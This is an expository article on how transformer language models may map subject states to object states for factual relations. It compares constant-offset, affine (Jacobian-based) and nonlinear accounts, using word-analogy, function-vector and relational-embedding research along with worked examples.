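# Three models of how a language model represents a relation: constant offset, affine map and nonlinear decoder

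## Subjects, relations and objects inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far. To complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", the network must store a fact about Miles Davis in its parameters and retrieve it. Researchers usually write such a fact as a triple: a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object (trumpet). The same relation links Carol Jantsch to "tuba". Inside the network, both subject and object are vectors, and researchers disagree about what kind of function maps the subject vector to the object vector. It might add a fixed vector, multiply by a fixed matrix and then add a vector, or do something that no single matrix can reproduce.

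Triples cover more than encyclopaedia facts. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues assembled 47 relations with more than 10,000 examples, including common sense (a banana is yellow), word knowledge and social bias (a doctor is a man). *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) extends the triple to a context, a query and an answer, such as "Today I'm happy", "Is it a positive statement?" and "Yes".

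### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models that provided much of the early evidence, have about 50,000 of them. A common word is one token, while the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea takes four: "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". Answers are split the same way, so a network about to write "Washington" may first predict only "Wash".

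A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 in GPT-J and 48 in the largest GPT-2. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, always from earlier tokens to later ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already there, so that for a given token

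x(after this layer) = x(before it) + attention output + MLP output.

The vector for one token after one layer is an activation. It equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

After the last layer, the network applies the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score is the dot product of its vector with the final activation. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and the unembedding vectors were (1, 0) for "trumpet" and (0, 1) for "tuba". A final activation of (4, 1) would give "trumpet" a score of 4 and "tuba" a score of 1, so the network would predict "trumpet".

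### From the subject to the answer

In "Miles Davis plays the", the prediction comes from the vector at "the", but the facts about Davis build up at "Davis". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this process in GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 queries per model that the model answered correctly. At every layer, they applied the unembedding to the vector at the subject's last token, as though that layer were the final one, and counted how many of the 50 top-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired".

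The share of such tokens climbed through the layers to nearly 50%, a build-up that Geva and colleagues call enrichment. In the raw token vectors, the subject token with the highest share averaged only 19% in GPT-2 and 29% in GPT-J. When they silenced ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2, the share fell by about 88%, while silencing attention instead reduced it by less than 30%.

The model then extracts the attribute in its upper layers. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in those layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention from the last token to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, but in earlier layers, so the relation reaches the last token before the subject's attributes do. In 68.2% of queries, at least one attention layer of GPT-2 then wrote an update to the last position whose top-scoring token was already the model's final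 answer. That answer ranked, on average, only about 1,000th in the subject's own vector, so attention selects one attribute from many.

The details vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT models and most LLaMA models, but found that the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLPs in Qwen models. Extraction is also not always selective. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, that extract "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about his country. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, accordingly describe recall as several mechanisms whose outputs add up.

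Even so, the answer is present at the subject's last token by the middle of the network, which is the main point for relations. The same holds in newer models. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained probes (small models that read a property out of activations) on five models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. For facts about people, they measured the reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 if the probe ranks it first, 1/2 if second, and so on. The average rose from 0.44 on the raw token vectors to 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually between half and four fifths of the way through the network. They add that the evidence in these pretrained models is only correlational. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge similar care in drawing conclusions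 from finding information inside a network.

### The two states and the function between them

Hernandez and colleagues formalized this picture. The subject state s is the activation at the subject's last token after a chosen middle layer. The object state o is the final-layer activation from which the network predicts the object's first token. In the example, s is the vector at "Davis" and o is the vector at "the". The relation function F is the network's computation of o from s, so o = F(s) for a fixed prompt.

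One can evaluate F at any vector by stopping the network at the chosen layer, replacing the activation at "Davis" with that vector, running the remaining layers, and taking the final activation at "the". Changing the prompt to "Miles Davis was born in" changes F but not s, because the activation at a token depends only on the text up to that token. In "The capital of France is", the relation words come before the subject, so they affect s.

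Treating o as a function of s alone is a slight idealisation. Some information about the subject may already have moved to later positions before the chosen layer, and replacing the vector at "Davis" does not remove it. Geva and colleagues report the same limitation in their blocking experiments.

### Offsets, affine maps and Jacobians

Two coordinates are enough to show the mathematics.

An offset is a fixed vector added to every input. With b = (3, −1), the input (1, 2) becomes (4, 1) and the input (0, 5) becomes (3, 4). The difference between the two points is (1, −3) both before and after, because an offset moves every point by the same distance in the same direction.

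An affine map multiplies its input by a matrix W and then adds a vector b. Let W have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), and let b = (1, 0). For the input (1, 2), the matrix gives 2·1 + 0·2 = 2 and 1·1 + 1·2 = 3, and adding b gives (3, 3). For the input (0, 5), the matrix gives (0, 5), and adding b gives (1, 5). The outputs differ by (2, −2), whereas the inputs differed by (1, −3), so the map has changed the arrangement of the points. Strictly, a linear map has no b. Papers on relations often call both kinds of map "linear", but *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes them.

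The Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, also applies to functions that are not affine. It gives the rate at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate at one point. For example, the Jacobian of G(x, y) = (x², xy) has the rows (2x, 0) and (y, x). At the point (1, 2), where G equals (1, 2), these rows are (2, 0) and (2, 1). If x grows by 0.1, the predicted change in the output is (0.2, 0.2), which gives (1.2, 2.2), and the true output is (1.21, 2.2). If x grows by 2, the predicted output is (5, 6) and the true output is (9, 6).

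The Jacobian at a point and the function's value there thus define an affine map that is accurate nearby but may be badly wrong further away. In the example, W is the Jacobian and b is (−1, −2). If the function is itself affine, the Jacobian equals W at every point and the approximation holds everywhere. Jacobians are therefore useful for relations. Hernandez and colleagues estimate one W and one b by averaging over a handful of subjects, and the average is a good summary only if F behaves in much the same way at all of them.

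### The three rival models

"Model" here means a hypothesis about the network, not the network itself.

The translation model approximates o as s + b, with one vector b for the whole relation. The affine model approximates o as Ws + b, with one matrix W and one vector b for the whole relation. A nonlinear decoder is any function from s to o, or from s directly to the answer, that no single affine map approximates over the relation's subjects.

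All three models describe a map from one vector to another. A separate claim, about linear features, is that a single property, such as being a musician, corresponds to a direction in activation space.

### Faithfulness

Researchers can compare the three models by their faithfulness, the proportion of subjects for which a fitted map gives the same top token as the full network. To measure it, one puts s through the map, applies the unembedding to the result, and checks whether the highest-scoring token matches the network's top token.

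Faithfulness compares tokens, so a map can be faithful even when its output vector is inaccurate. In the two-token vocabulary above, the network's o was (4, 1). A map that returned (2, 1) would give a quite different vector, but it would still count as faithful for that subject because "trumpet" would win by 2 to 1. The map's token is compared with the network's answer, even if that answer is wrong. If the network gives "piano" for a violinist, a faithful map gives "piano" too. Hernandez and colleagues test only on facts that the network gets right, so matching the network's answer also means matching the true one. Ravfogel and colleagues score their probes against the true answer, which is a different measure whenever the network errs.

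Faithfulness varies widely between relations. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, fitted affine maps on OLMo-3-7B and measured 87.5% faithfulness for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. They also show how first-token scoring can overstate a map's accuracy. When asked where people studied, the model begins its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 subjects, so a map that produces "University" for all 54 is scored as correct on them without identifying any institution. Relations with few possible answers raise a similar concern, since a map can do well on gender by choosing between two words.

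### What a good fit shows

Suppose a map fitted on eight musicians gives the network's answer for nearly all the others. This supports a predictive reading, on which the map can be used to forecast the network's output reliably from s without running the remaining layers. Agreement on subjects outside the fitting set is the right kind of evidence for that reading, and more of it strengthens the case.

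On a mechanistic reading, the map also describes how the network computes o. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate activations also match at each layer. A single matrix does little to meet the second standard, because it maps a middle layer directly to the last one and has no intermediate steps to compare with the network's.

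The layers that the affine map skips contain many operations that are not affine, including the softmax that sets attention weights, the activation function inside each MLP, and the normalisation that rescales vectors between them. Together, these operations can still behave almost like one matrix on the subjects of one relation under one prompt. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on random facts so that its mechanism could be inspected. A separate matrix for each relation recovers the answers almost perfectly from the subject's vector. Their interventions indicate that the network itself gets the answer from an MLP that uses the relation to select which part of the subject's vector to pass on, a step that the matrices do not contain.

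Even a perfect fit can leave the mechanism undecided. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a tiny network trained on exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Researchers tested two candidate algorithms for how the network computes it and found perfect implementations of both in the same network.

Still, a good fit is some evidence about mechanism. If an affine map of s alone gives the right answer for new subjects, and the relation has too many possible answers for guessing to work, then s must already contain the answer in a form that an affine map can extract. The network therefore can't be finding the answer only in later layers. But the later layers may not use the information in that form. Hernandez and colleagues raise this objection, noting that the encodings might be "correlative rather than causal".

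Their test runs the map backwards. They take the object state that the network produces for Cat Stevens, whose instrument is the guitar, and use an approximate inverse of W to compute the change to the vector at "Davis" that should produce it. Then they make that change and let the network finish. If it now predicts "guitar", the later layers respond to the directions that W picks out. A successful edit therefore ties the map to information that the network uses, but it doesn't show the steps in between, because a network that reached its answer through a dozen attention heads could pass the test as easily as one that applied a single matrix.

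## A relation as a constant offset

Under the translation model, o is close to s + b, and for "capital of" the same b must serve France, Japan and every other country. To estimate b, one takes a few example pairs, subtracts each subject state from its object state, and averages the differences:

b = mean of (o − s).

The offset b that gives the smallest total squared error on the examples is the mean of o − s. The derivative of that total with respect to b is zero only when the errors, o − s − b, add up to zero, which makes b equal to that mean.

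Suppose three musicians have subject states (1, 2), (0, 5) and (2, 1), and the network's object states are (4, 1), (4, 3) and (4, 1). The differences are (3, −1), (4, −2) and (2, 0), and their mean is (3, −1). Adding this mean to the subject states gives (4, 1), (3, 4) and (5, 0). If the first coordinate is the score of "trumpet" and the second the score of "tuba", the network outputs "trumpet" all three times, while the offset gives "trumpet", "tuba" and "trumpet", so the offset's faithfulness is two out of three.

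Hernandez and colleagues use this estimator as a baseline for their affine maps. They also try the simpler case b = 0, in which they apply the unembedding directly to the subject state.

Adding a constant vector to a middle-layer activation can produce a final-layer activation only if both layers use roughly the same coordinates. This is plausible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The translation model would hold exactly if attention copied the subject's vector to the last position and the remaining layers added the same update for every subject.

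### The parallelogram

Take two subjects with states s and s'. Under the translation model their object states are o = s + b and o' = s' + b. Subtracting one equation from the other removes b:

o − o' = s − s'.

The step from the Berlin state to the Paris state must therefore match the step from Germany to France in length and direction, so the four points form a parallelogram. The same equation can also be used to solve analogies, since o = o' − s' + s. Subtracting the Germany state from the Berlin state and adding the France state gives the Paris state.

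This condition is demanding because every difference between the subject states for France and Germany, including those in language, cuisine and history, must remain unchanged in the object states. The network only needs an object state for France that scores "Paris" above every other token, so a translation can be faithful even when the parallelogram is inexact.

### Word vectors and analogies

The idea is older than transformers. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method now known as word2vec, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. In its skip-gram version, a network without hidden layers learns the vectors by using each word to predict the words around it.

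To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", they computed biggest − big + small. They then discarded the three words in the question and searched the rest of the vocabulary for the vector with the highest cosine similarity to the result, meaning the smallest angle. This is the estimator above with a single example pair. The best-known case is king − man + woman, which is nearest to "queen". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) reports an example closer to the present topic, that Madrid − Spain + France is closer to Paris than to any other word vector.

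For a systematic test, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,869 semantic questions, about relations such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 syntactic ones, about relations such as plurals and past tenses. Only an exact match counted as correct. Skip-gram vectors with 640 dimensions gave correct answers to 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the syntactic ones, compared with 9% and 36% for an earlier recurrent network trained on the same data.

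### When the arithmetic has to work

These vectors are not trained to solve analogies, so their success at solving them needs an explanation. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) derives one from how often words occur together.

Skip-gram learns two vectors for each word, a word vector and a context vector for when the word appears as a neighbour. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

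PMI(x, w) = log [p(x, w) / (p(x) p(w))].

If training fits the data perfectly, the dot product of x's word vector with w's context vector equals PMI(x, w) minus a constant. Now take the offset between two words x and y, and its dot product with the context vector of any third word w. The constant and p(w) both cancel, which leaves

PMI(x, w) − PMI(y, w) = log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)].

If the context vectors span the space, their dot products with the offset determine it completely. Two pairs therefore have the same offset exactly when, for every word in the vocabulary, the ratio of its frequency near the first member to its frequency near the second is the same in both pairs. For the offset between "king" and "queen" to equal the offset between "man" and "woman", a word such as "beard" that appears three times as often near "king" as near "queen" must also appear three times as often near "man"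 as near "woman".

Their main theorem replaces the whole vocabulary with a condition on the words in the analogy. It uses a quantity they call csPMI, equal to PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y), and it needs two more assumptions: every context vector is the same multiple λ of its word vector, and every word has the same probability ρ of appearing in its own context. Expanding the squared distance between two word vectors then gives

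λ |x − y|² = 2 log ρ − csPMI(x, y),

so words with a high csPMI lie close together. Opposite sides of a parallelogram are equal in length. For pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), this requires csPMI(x₁, y₁) = csPMI(x₂, y₂) and csPMI(x₁, x₂) = csPMI(y₁, y₂), and the four points must also lie in one plane.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, although Ethayarajh and colleagues present them as both. Let the first pair be (0, 0) and (3, 1), and the second (1, 1) and (4, 0). All four points lie in a plane and both pairs of opposite sides match in length, but the offsets are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The condition on ratios does not have this problem.

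Real word vectors satisfy the assumptions only roughly. Across random word pairs, the correlation between squared distance and negative csPMI is about 0.5. The theory still helps predict which analogies fail. Over the 14 categories of the Mikolov test, accuracy falls as csPMI varies more from pair to pair, with a correlation of −0.70. Accuracy also depends on how often the words in a pair co-occur, because skip-gram fits rare pairs poorly. It is 95.4% for common countries and their capitals, which have a median of 3,436.5 co-occurrences in Wikipedia, but only 9.2% for countries and their currencies, which have a median of 19.

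The proof depends on the identity between dot products and PMI, which describes a shallow network trained on neighbouring words. The proof does not apply to the subject and object states of a transformer, so the parallelogram has to be checked there by experiment.

### The answer may already be nearby

The analogy test searches for the nearest word, so it can succeed either because the offset is good or because the starting word was already close to the answer. "Screaming" is close to "scream", so adding almost any short vector to "scream" and searching for the nearest word other than "scream" may well return "screaming". This weakness affects every later use of the test.

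In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) allowed the three question words as answers and found that the nearest word to the landing point was the starting word in 93% of cases and the other pair's answer in 5%. A baseline that ignored the offset and returned the starting word's nearest neighbour scored 0.70 on plurals. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still scored 0.45.

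Reversing the questions lowered accuracy by 0.11 on average, although a consistent offset should work equally well in reverse, as the same vector with its sign flipped. Accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.53 for common capitals, and from 0.69 to 0.17 for US cities and their states. The drop for states occurred because several cities share one state and so cannot all have the same offset.

In one of the vector spaces Linzen trained, the offset method averaged 0.60 over all categories, 0.36 better than the nearest-neighbour baseline. So nearness accounts for less than half of the overall score, though it accounts for much of the score on plurals.

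A fuller reply came from Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*. They agree that the test is flawed and show why algebraically. Let x be the starting word, y its answer and r the offset from another pair. Apart from the lengths of the vectors, the score of the right answer is

(x + r) · y = x · y + r · (y − x) + r · x.

The first term is the similarity between the two words of the pair. Only the middle term reflects the agreement between offsets that the test is supposed to measure, and the last term does not involve the answer. Across 40 relations in word2vec vectors, the similarity term was large, while the agreement term was positive but almost always smaller.

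They also point out that if all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every country-to-capital offset points in roughly the same direction, even when the pairs are wrong. The offset from France to Beijing would be much like the offset from China to Paris. This shared direction encodes the change from country to city, but not which city belongs to which country.

The pairing consistency score compares true word pairs with shuffled ones. It is the probability that two true offsets are more alike than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 is chance. Word2vec vectors scored 0.851 on inflections such as plurals, 0.679 on derived words, 0.559 on encyclopaedic relations such as capitals, and 0.539 on lexical relations such as synonyms. The encyclopaedic offsets shared a direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.198, but shuffling the pairs reduced it only to 0.170.

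By this measure, word vectors therefore have constant offsets for grammatical relations but almost none for factual ones. This is some evidence against the translation model of factual relations, although a transformer may arrange its activations differently.

### Additive updates in GPT-2

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) provided early evidence from transformers in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They studied nine tasks but concentrated on three: naming capitals, uppercasing a word and forming the past tense. Their most detailed results come from GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers.

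When the prompt asked for the capital of Poland, applying the unembedding to the vector at the last position gave "Poland" as the top token in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. The change came when the MLP in layer 19 added its output to the residual stream. If that output means "replace a country with its capital", adding it to the vector for a different country should produce that country's capital.

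To test this, they used prompts that lead the network to predict a country without suggesting capitals. These prompts repeat random words, as in "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which the network naturally continues with "China". They then replaced the outputs of the MLPs in roughly the last six layers with the single vector taken from the Poland prompt. On average, the correct capital rose from about 10th to 3rd place among the network's predictions.

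Adding the relation's vector made the correct answer the top token for 21.3% of capitals, 53.5% of uppercased words and 7.8% of past tenses. In about 37% of the capital cases the vector had no real effect, and the network usually still predicted the country. Subtracting the uppercasing vector made answers lowercase, as a constant offset should.

These results show that a fixed vector can push many subjects towards their own answers, but not that it is usually enough, since four in five capital cities failed to reach first place. Merullo and colleagues chose the layers by hand for one small model, and in GPT-J the method worked well for uppercasing but only weakly for capital cities and past tenses. The weak past-tense results are consistent with *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, which found that additive operators could not reproduce morphology in GPT-J.

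Another difference is that the vector acts at the last position, once the network's running prediction there is the subject token, whereas the translation model starts from the activation at the subject's own position. Merullo and colleagues did not find this pattern for relations in which several subjects share an answer, such as people and their nationalities. They were unsure how it relates to the route that Geva and colleagues traced, in which attention extracts an attribute from an already enriched subject representation.

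### A parallelogram inside part of the activation

Besides a word's meaning, an activation records its spelling, capitalization and grammatical number, and these other details do not fully cancel in a sum such as Athens − Greece + China. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, proposed that the parallelogram holds in the part of the activation that carries meaning.

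The experiments used Llama-2-7b, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. The vector for a word was the activation at its last token, in a chosen layer, when the word followed a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to". For a sum such as Athens − Greece + China, the test was whether the nearest vector among all the words in the task was the right one, here "Beijing".

Nearest-neighbour accuracy was 47% on raw activations. It rose to 80% after Feucht and colleagues multiplied every activation by a matrix built from the network's attention heads. An attention head reads from an activation through one matrix and writes to the residual stream through another, so the product of the two determines what information the head can pass on. The same group had earlier identified concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a word from earlier in the text, and token induction heads, which copy its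 exact form. They built their matrix by adding up the products for the top 80 concept induction heads.

The sum has full rank, so it does not strictly discard anything. But the arithmetic stayed accurate when only the sum's strongest directions were kept and the rest were set to zero, even with as few as 256 of the 4,096. For capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the network itself did when prompted with five worked examples.

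As one would expect, concept heads helped with capitals and family terms, while token heads helped with spelling changes such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either set, but plural verbs worked only with token heads. A matrix that summed all the heads did worse on most tasks, which suggests that the gain comes from selecting particular information.

The nearness problem is smaller here but remains. The words in the question were still eligible as answers, and many of the wrong answers were one of those words. However, the search covered only the words in the task, which is much easier than searching a full vocabulary.

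This result gives the translation model qualified support. The offset connects projected activations, not the activations themselves, and both words come from the same layer. The 80% figure therefore describes how Llama-2-7b arranges countries and capitals relative to each other, but does not measure whether the network produces the object state by adding an offset to the subject state.

Even after the projection, a constant offset failed for some relations. Feucht and colleagues expected this for "opposite", because the same offset would have to lead from "possible" to "impossible" and back. The offset also did badly on relations where many subjects share an answer, such as a word and its first letter.

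### Function vectors

A function vector is easy to mistake for b because it is also a constant vector that makes a network carry out a relation. The two differ in what happens after the addition.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about which task a prompt's examples demonstrate. Their prompts contained several example pairs, such as words and their antonyms, followed by a new word to complete. They recorded each head's average output at the last position over many such prompts. Then they shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J they selected the top 10 of 448 heads, and the function vector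 for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs.

Adding this vector about a third of the way through the network, at the last position of a prompt with no examples, makes the network perform the task. Across six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%, counting only questions that each model could answer when it had ten examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) notes that Hendel and colleagues also discovered such vectors at the same time. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) refines the method by extracting a separate vector from each prompt instead of averaging over many.

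The translation model predicts s + b, which leaves only the unembedding to compute. With a function vector, the network computes G(h + v), where h is the activation at the insertion point, v is the function vector and G is all the layers that follow, including their attention, MLPs and normalisation. The vector only has to specify the task, and the later layers can carry it out through any computation they can implement.

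Todd and colleagues tested whether function vectors are ordinary word-vector offsets and gave three arguments that they are not. One is that function vectors work for antonyms, which no constant offset can handle, for the reason given for "opposite".

The capitals vector might work simply by making all capitals more likely, since applying the unembedding to it gives high scores to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". One test of this replaced the vector with new ones constructed to give the same scores to the top 100 tokens, or to all 50,000. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples.

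| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The middle column is strong evidence that raising the scores of likely answers is not enough, except to some extent for capitals. The last column is harder to interpret because matching 50,000 scores almost determines a vector of a few thousand coordinates. A good result there may only mean that the matching largely recovered the original vector.

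Finally, they argue from depth that function vectors are not direct offsets to the answer. Function vectors work best in early and middle layers, and their effect drops almost to zero about two thirds of the way through the network. A direct offset would work at least as well near the end, and the vectors that Merullo and colleagues found do work best in late layers.

Depth alone does not rule out that the later layers act on the vector as an affine map. If they did, G(h + v) would equal G(h) plus a fixed vector, and the same tokens would gain most for every query. But Todd and colleagues found that inserting the capitals vector most raised the probability of tokens that begin Pretoria, Johannesburg and Durban for the query "South Africa", and Damascus, Aleppo and Raqqa for "Syria". "London" and "Moscow" gained much less in both cases. The later layers must therefore combine the vector with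 the particular country in a non-affine way.

A parallelogram does appear among the function vectors themselves. Given a list of countries, a model can be asked to copy the first item, copy the last, or name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues computed last-copy + first-capital − first-copy, hoping for a vector that would make the model name the capital of the last country. In GPT-J this vector reached 60% accuracy, against 32% for the same model with ten worked examples. The method worked less well in other cases. For translating the last word into French it reached 6%, against 45% with examples. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the capitals vector reached 37%, against 73% for a vector extracted directly from examples.

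## A relation as an affine map estimated from Jacobians

An affine map can rotate, stretch and discard parts of the subject state before shifting it, whereas an offset can only shift it. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) represented relations as matrices long before transformers existed. It gave every concept a vector and every relation a matrix, so that multiplying Colin's vector by the matrix for "father" should give a vector close to that of Colin's father. Unlike an affine map, their linear relational embedding (LRE) had no added vector b.

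### Matrices learned together with the vectors

One of their test problems used the numbers 0 to 9 and nine operations, such as +3 and −1, with results that wrap around after 9, so 9 + 3 gives 2. Matrices can solve it exactly in two dimensions if the ten numbers are spaced 36 degrees apart on a circle, because each operation is then a rotation. For example, +3 rotates the number 4 by 108 degrees, from 144 to 252 degrees, which is the position of 7. A constant offset cannot solve the problem, because ten steps of +1 must lead back to the starting number, and adding the same vector ten times does so only if that vector is zero.

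Paccanaro and Hinton let gradient ascent find both the vectors and the matrices. Minimising the distance between each product and the right answer would not work, since that distance is zero when every vector and matrix is zero. They therefore treated the product as a noisy copy of one of the known concepts. With R for the relation's matrix and a for the starting vector, each concept v received a probability proportional to

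exp(−|Ra − v|²),

and training maximised the probability of the right concept. From 70 of the 90 possible triples, the method learned ten vectors in a rough circle and nine near-rotations, which together gave the right answer to all 90.

Linear Relational Embedding also learned two family trees with 24 people, 12 relations and 112 triples, using vectors of only three coordinates. When Paccanaro and Hinton held out 12 triples, it completed all of them. In one run they removed every triple naming Colin's aunts, and the method still found both, because the remaining triples were enough to determine the meaning of "aunt" and everyone's place in the tree. Hinton's 1986 neural network for the same task typically made one or two errors with only four triples held out.

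These results show that one matrix per relation can work when the concept vectors and matrices are trained together. In a language model, the subject states already exist and were trained to predict text, so experiments are needed to tell whether any single matrix fits them.

### Reading the matrix off the network

Eight pairs of subject and object states are too few to find W by regression. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so W has about 16.8 million entries, while eight pairs give only 32,768 equations. Infinitely many matrices fit the eight pairs exactly, and most of them fail on other pairs.

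Hernandez and colleagues instead estimated W from the network's derivatives. The Jacobian of F at a single subject gives all 16.8 million entries of W. A map estimated this way from eight subjects was more faithful than one fitted by regression to the same number of subjects.

The method starts from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value and slope there. Write J₁ for the Jacobian of F at the subject state s₁. Then for a subject state s near s₁,

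F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁) = J₁s + [F(s₁) − J₁s₁].

The right-hand side is an affine map whose matrix is J₁ and whose added vector is the expression in square brackets. Hernandez and colleagues repeated this at eight subjects of the same relation and averaged both parts:

W = mean of Jᵢ, b = mean of [F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ].

The function G(x, y) = (x², xy) from the introduction shows the effect of averaging. At (1, 2), the Jacobian has rows (2, 0) and (2, 1), and the added vector is (−1, −2). At (3, 1), the rows are (6, 0) and (1, 3), and the added vector is (−9, −3). Averaging gives a matrix with rows (4, 0) and (1.5, 2) and an added vector of (−5, −2.5). At the new point (2, 1), this map gives (3, 2.5), while G gives (4, 2). The map's output is wrong, but its first coordinate is the larger one, as in G's output, so the map is faithful there. An averaged map can be wrong even at the points used to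 estimate it. At (1, 2), this one gives (−1, 3), while G gives (1, 2).

Hernandez and colleagues begin each of the eight prompts with the other seven subjects and their answers as examples. This makes GPT-J more likely to continue "Miles Davis plays the" with an instrument than with some other plausible word. Because the examples differ for each subject, the Jacobians are averaged over prompts as well as subjects. Computing a full Jacobian takes one backward pass for every output coordinate. Rohweder and colleagues avoid most of these passes by computing only the product of each Jacobian with the vector of interest, which takes a small, constant number of passes.

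The estimate is fairly stable. For most relations, scores level off after about five examples. Four wordings of the question about capitals, from "The capital of France is" to a full question and answer, gave faithfulness between 0.84 and 0.87. The map also works about as well on subject states from prompts that contain only the subject.

One can also apply the map when the network gives a different answer. Hernandez and colleagues built 11,891 prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then begin the sentence a third time. GPT-J ranked the true answer first in only 2% of them. Applying the relation's map to the last mention of "England" put the true answer first in 54%. In these prompts the map shows what the subject state contains better than it predicts the network's next word.

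### What the average assumes

Any differentiable function has a Jacobian, so the procedure produces a W for every relation, whether or not the relation is close to affine. Hernandez and colleagues justify the average by writing

F(s) = Ws + b + ε(s),

where ε is the part of F that is not affine. They assume that both ε and its derivative average to zero over the relation's subjects. The mean Jacobian is W plus the mean derivative of ε, so under this assumption it equals W. Individual Jacobians may be far from W, provided that their errors cancel.

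The estimate of b is correct only if, in addition to this assumption, the error in the slope does not vary systematically with s. Suppose F(s) = s², with one coordinate and two subjects, at 0 and 2. The line 2s passes through both points, so its error is zero at each. The slopes of F at these points are 0 and 4, which average to 2, so the derivative of the error also averages to zero. The estimator finds the right slope, but for b it averages 0 and 4 − 4·2 = −4, which gives −2 instead of 0. Using mean F(sᵢ) − W · mean sᵢ avoids the problem and gives 2 − 2·1 = 0 here.

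A bias in b shifts every prediction by the same vector, which can change the top-ranked token but not the differences between predictions for different subjects. Errors in W do change those differences, and Hernandez and colleagues found a large error in W.

### Why the slope comes out too small

Between two subjects with states s₁ and s₂, the affine map predicts that the object state changes by W(s₂ − s₁). The true change is the integral of the Jacobian along a path from s₁ to s₂:

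F(s₂) − F(s₁) = ∫ F′(s) ds.

If F were affine, F′ would be the same everywhere on the path and the two expressions would be equal. To compare them, Hernandez and colleagues divided the length of the true change by the length of the predicted change along the same direction. A ratio of 1 would mean W has the right slope.

| Relation | True change divided by predicted change |
|---|---|
| Sport a professional athlete plays | 2.5 |
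| Category an object belongs to | 3.1 |
| Capital of a country | 4.2 |
| Birthplace suggested by a name | 4.3 |

All four ratios are well above 1, so F is flatter at the subjects than it is on average between them. This conflicts with the estimator's assumption that errors in the slope cancel, because the errors are all in the same direction.

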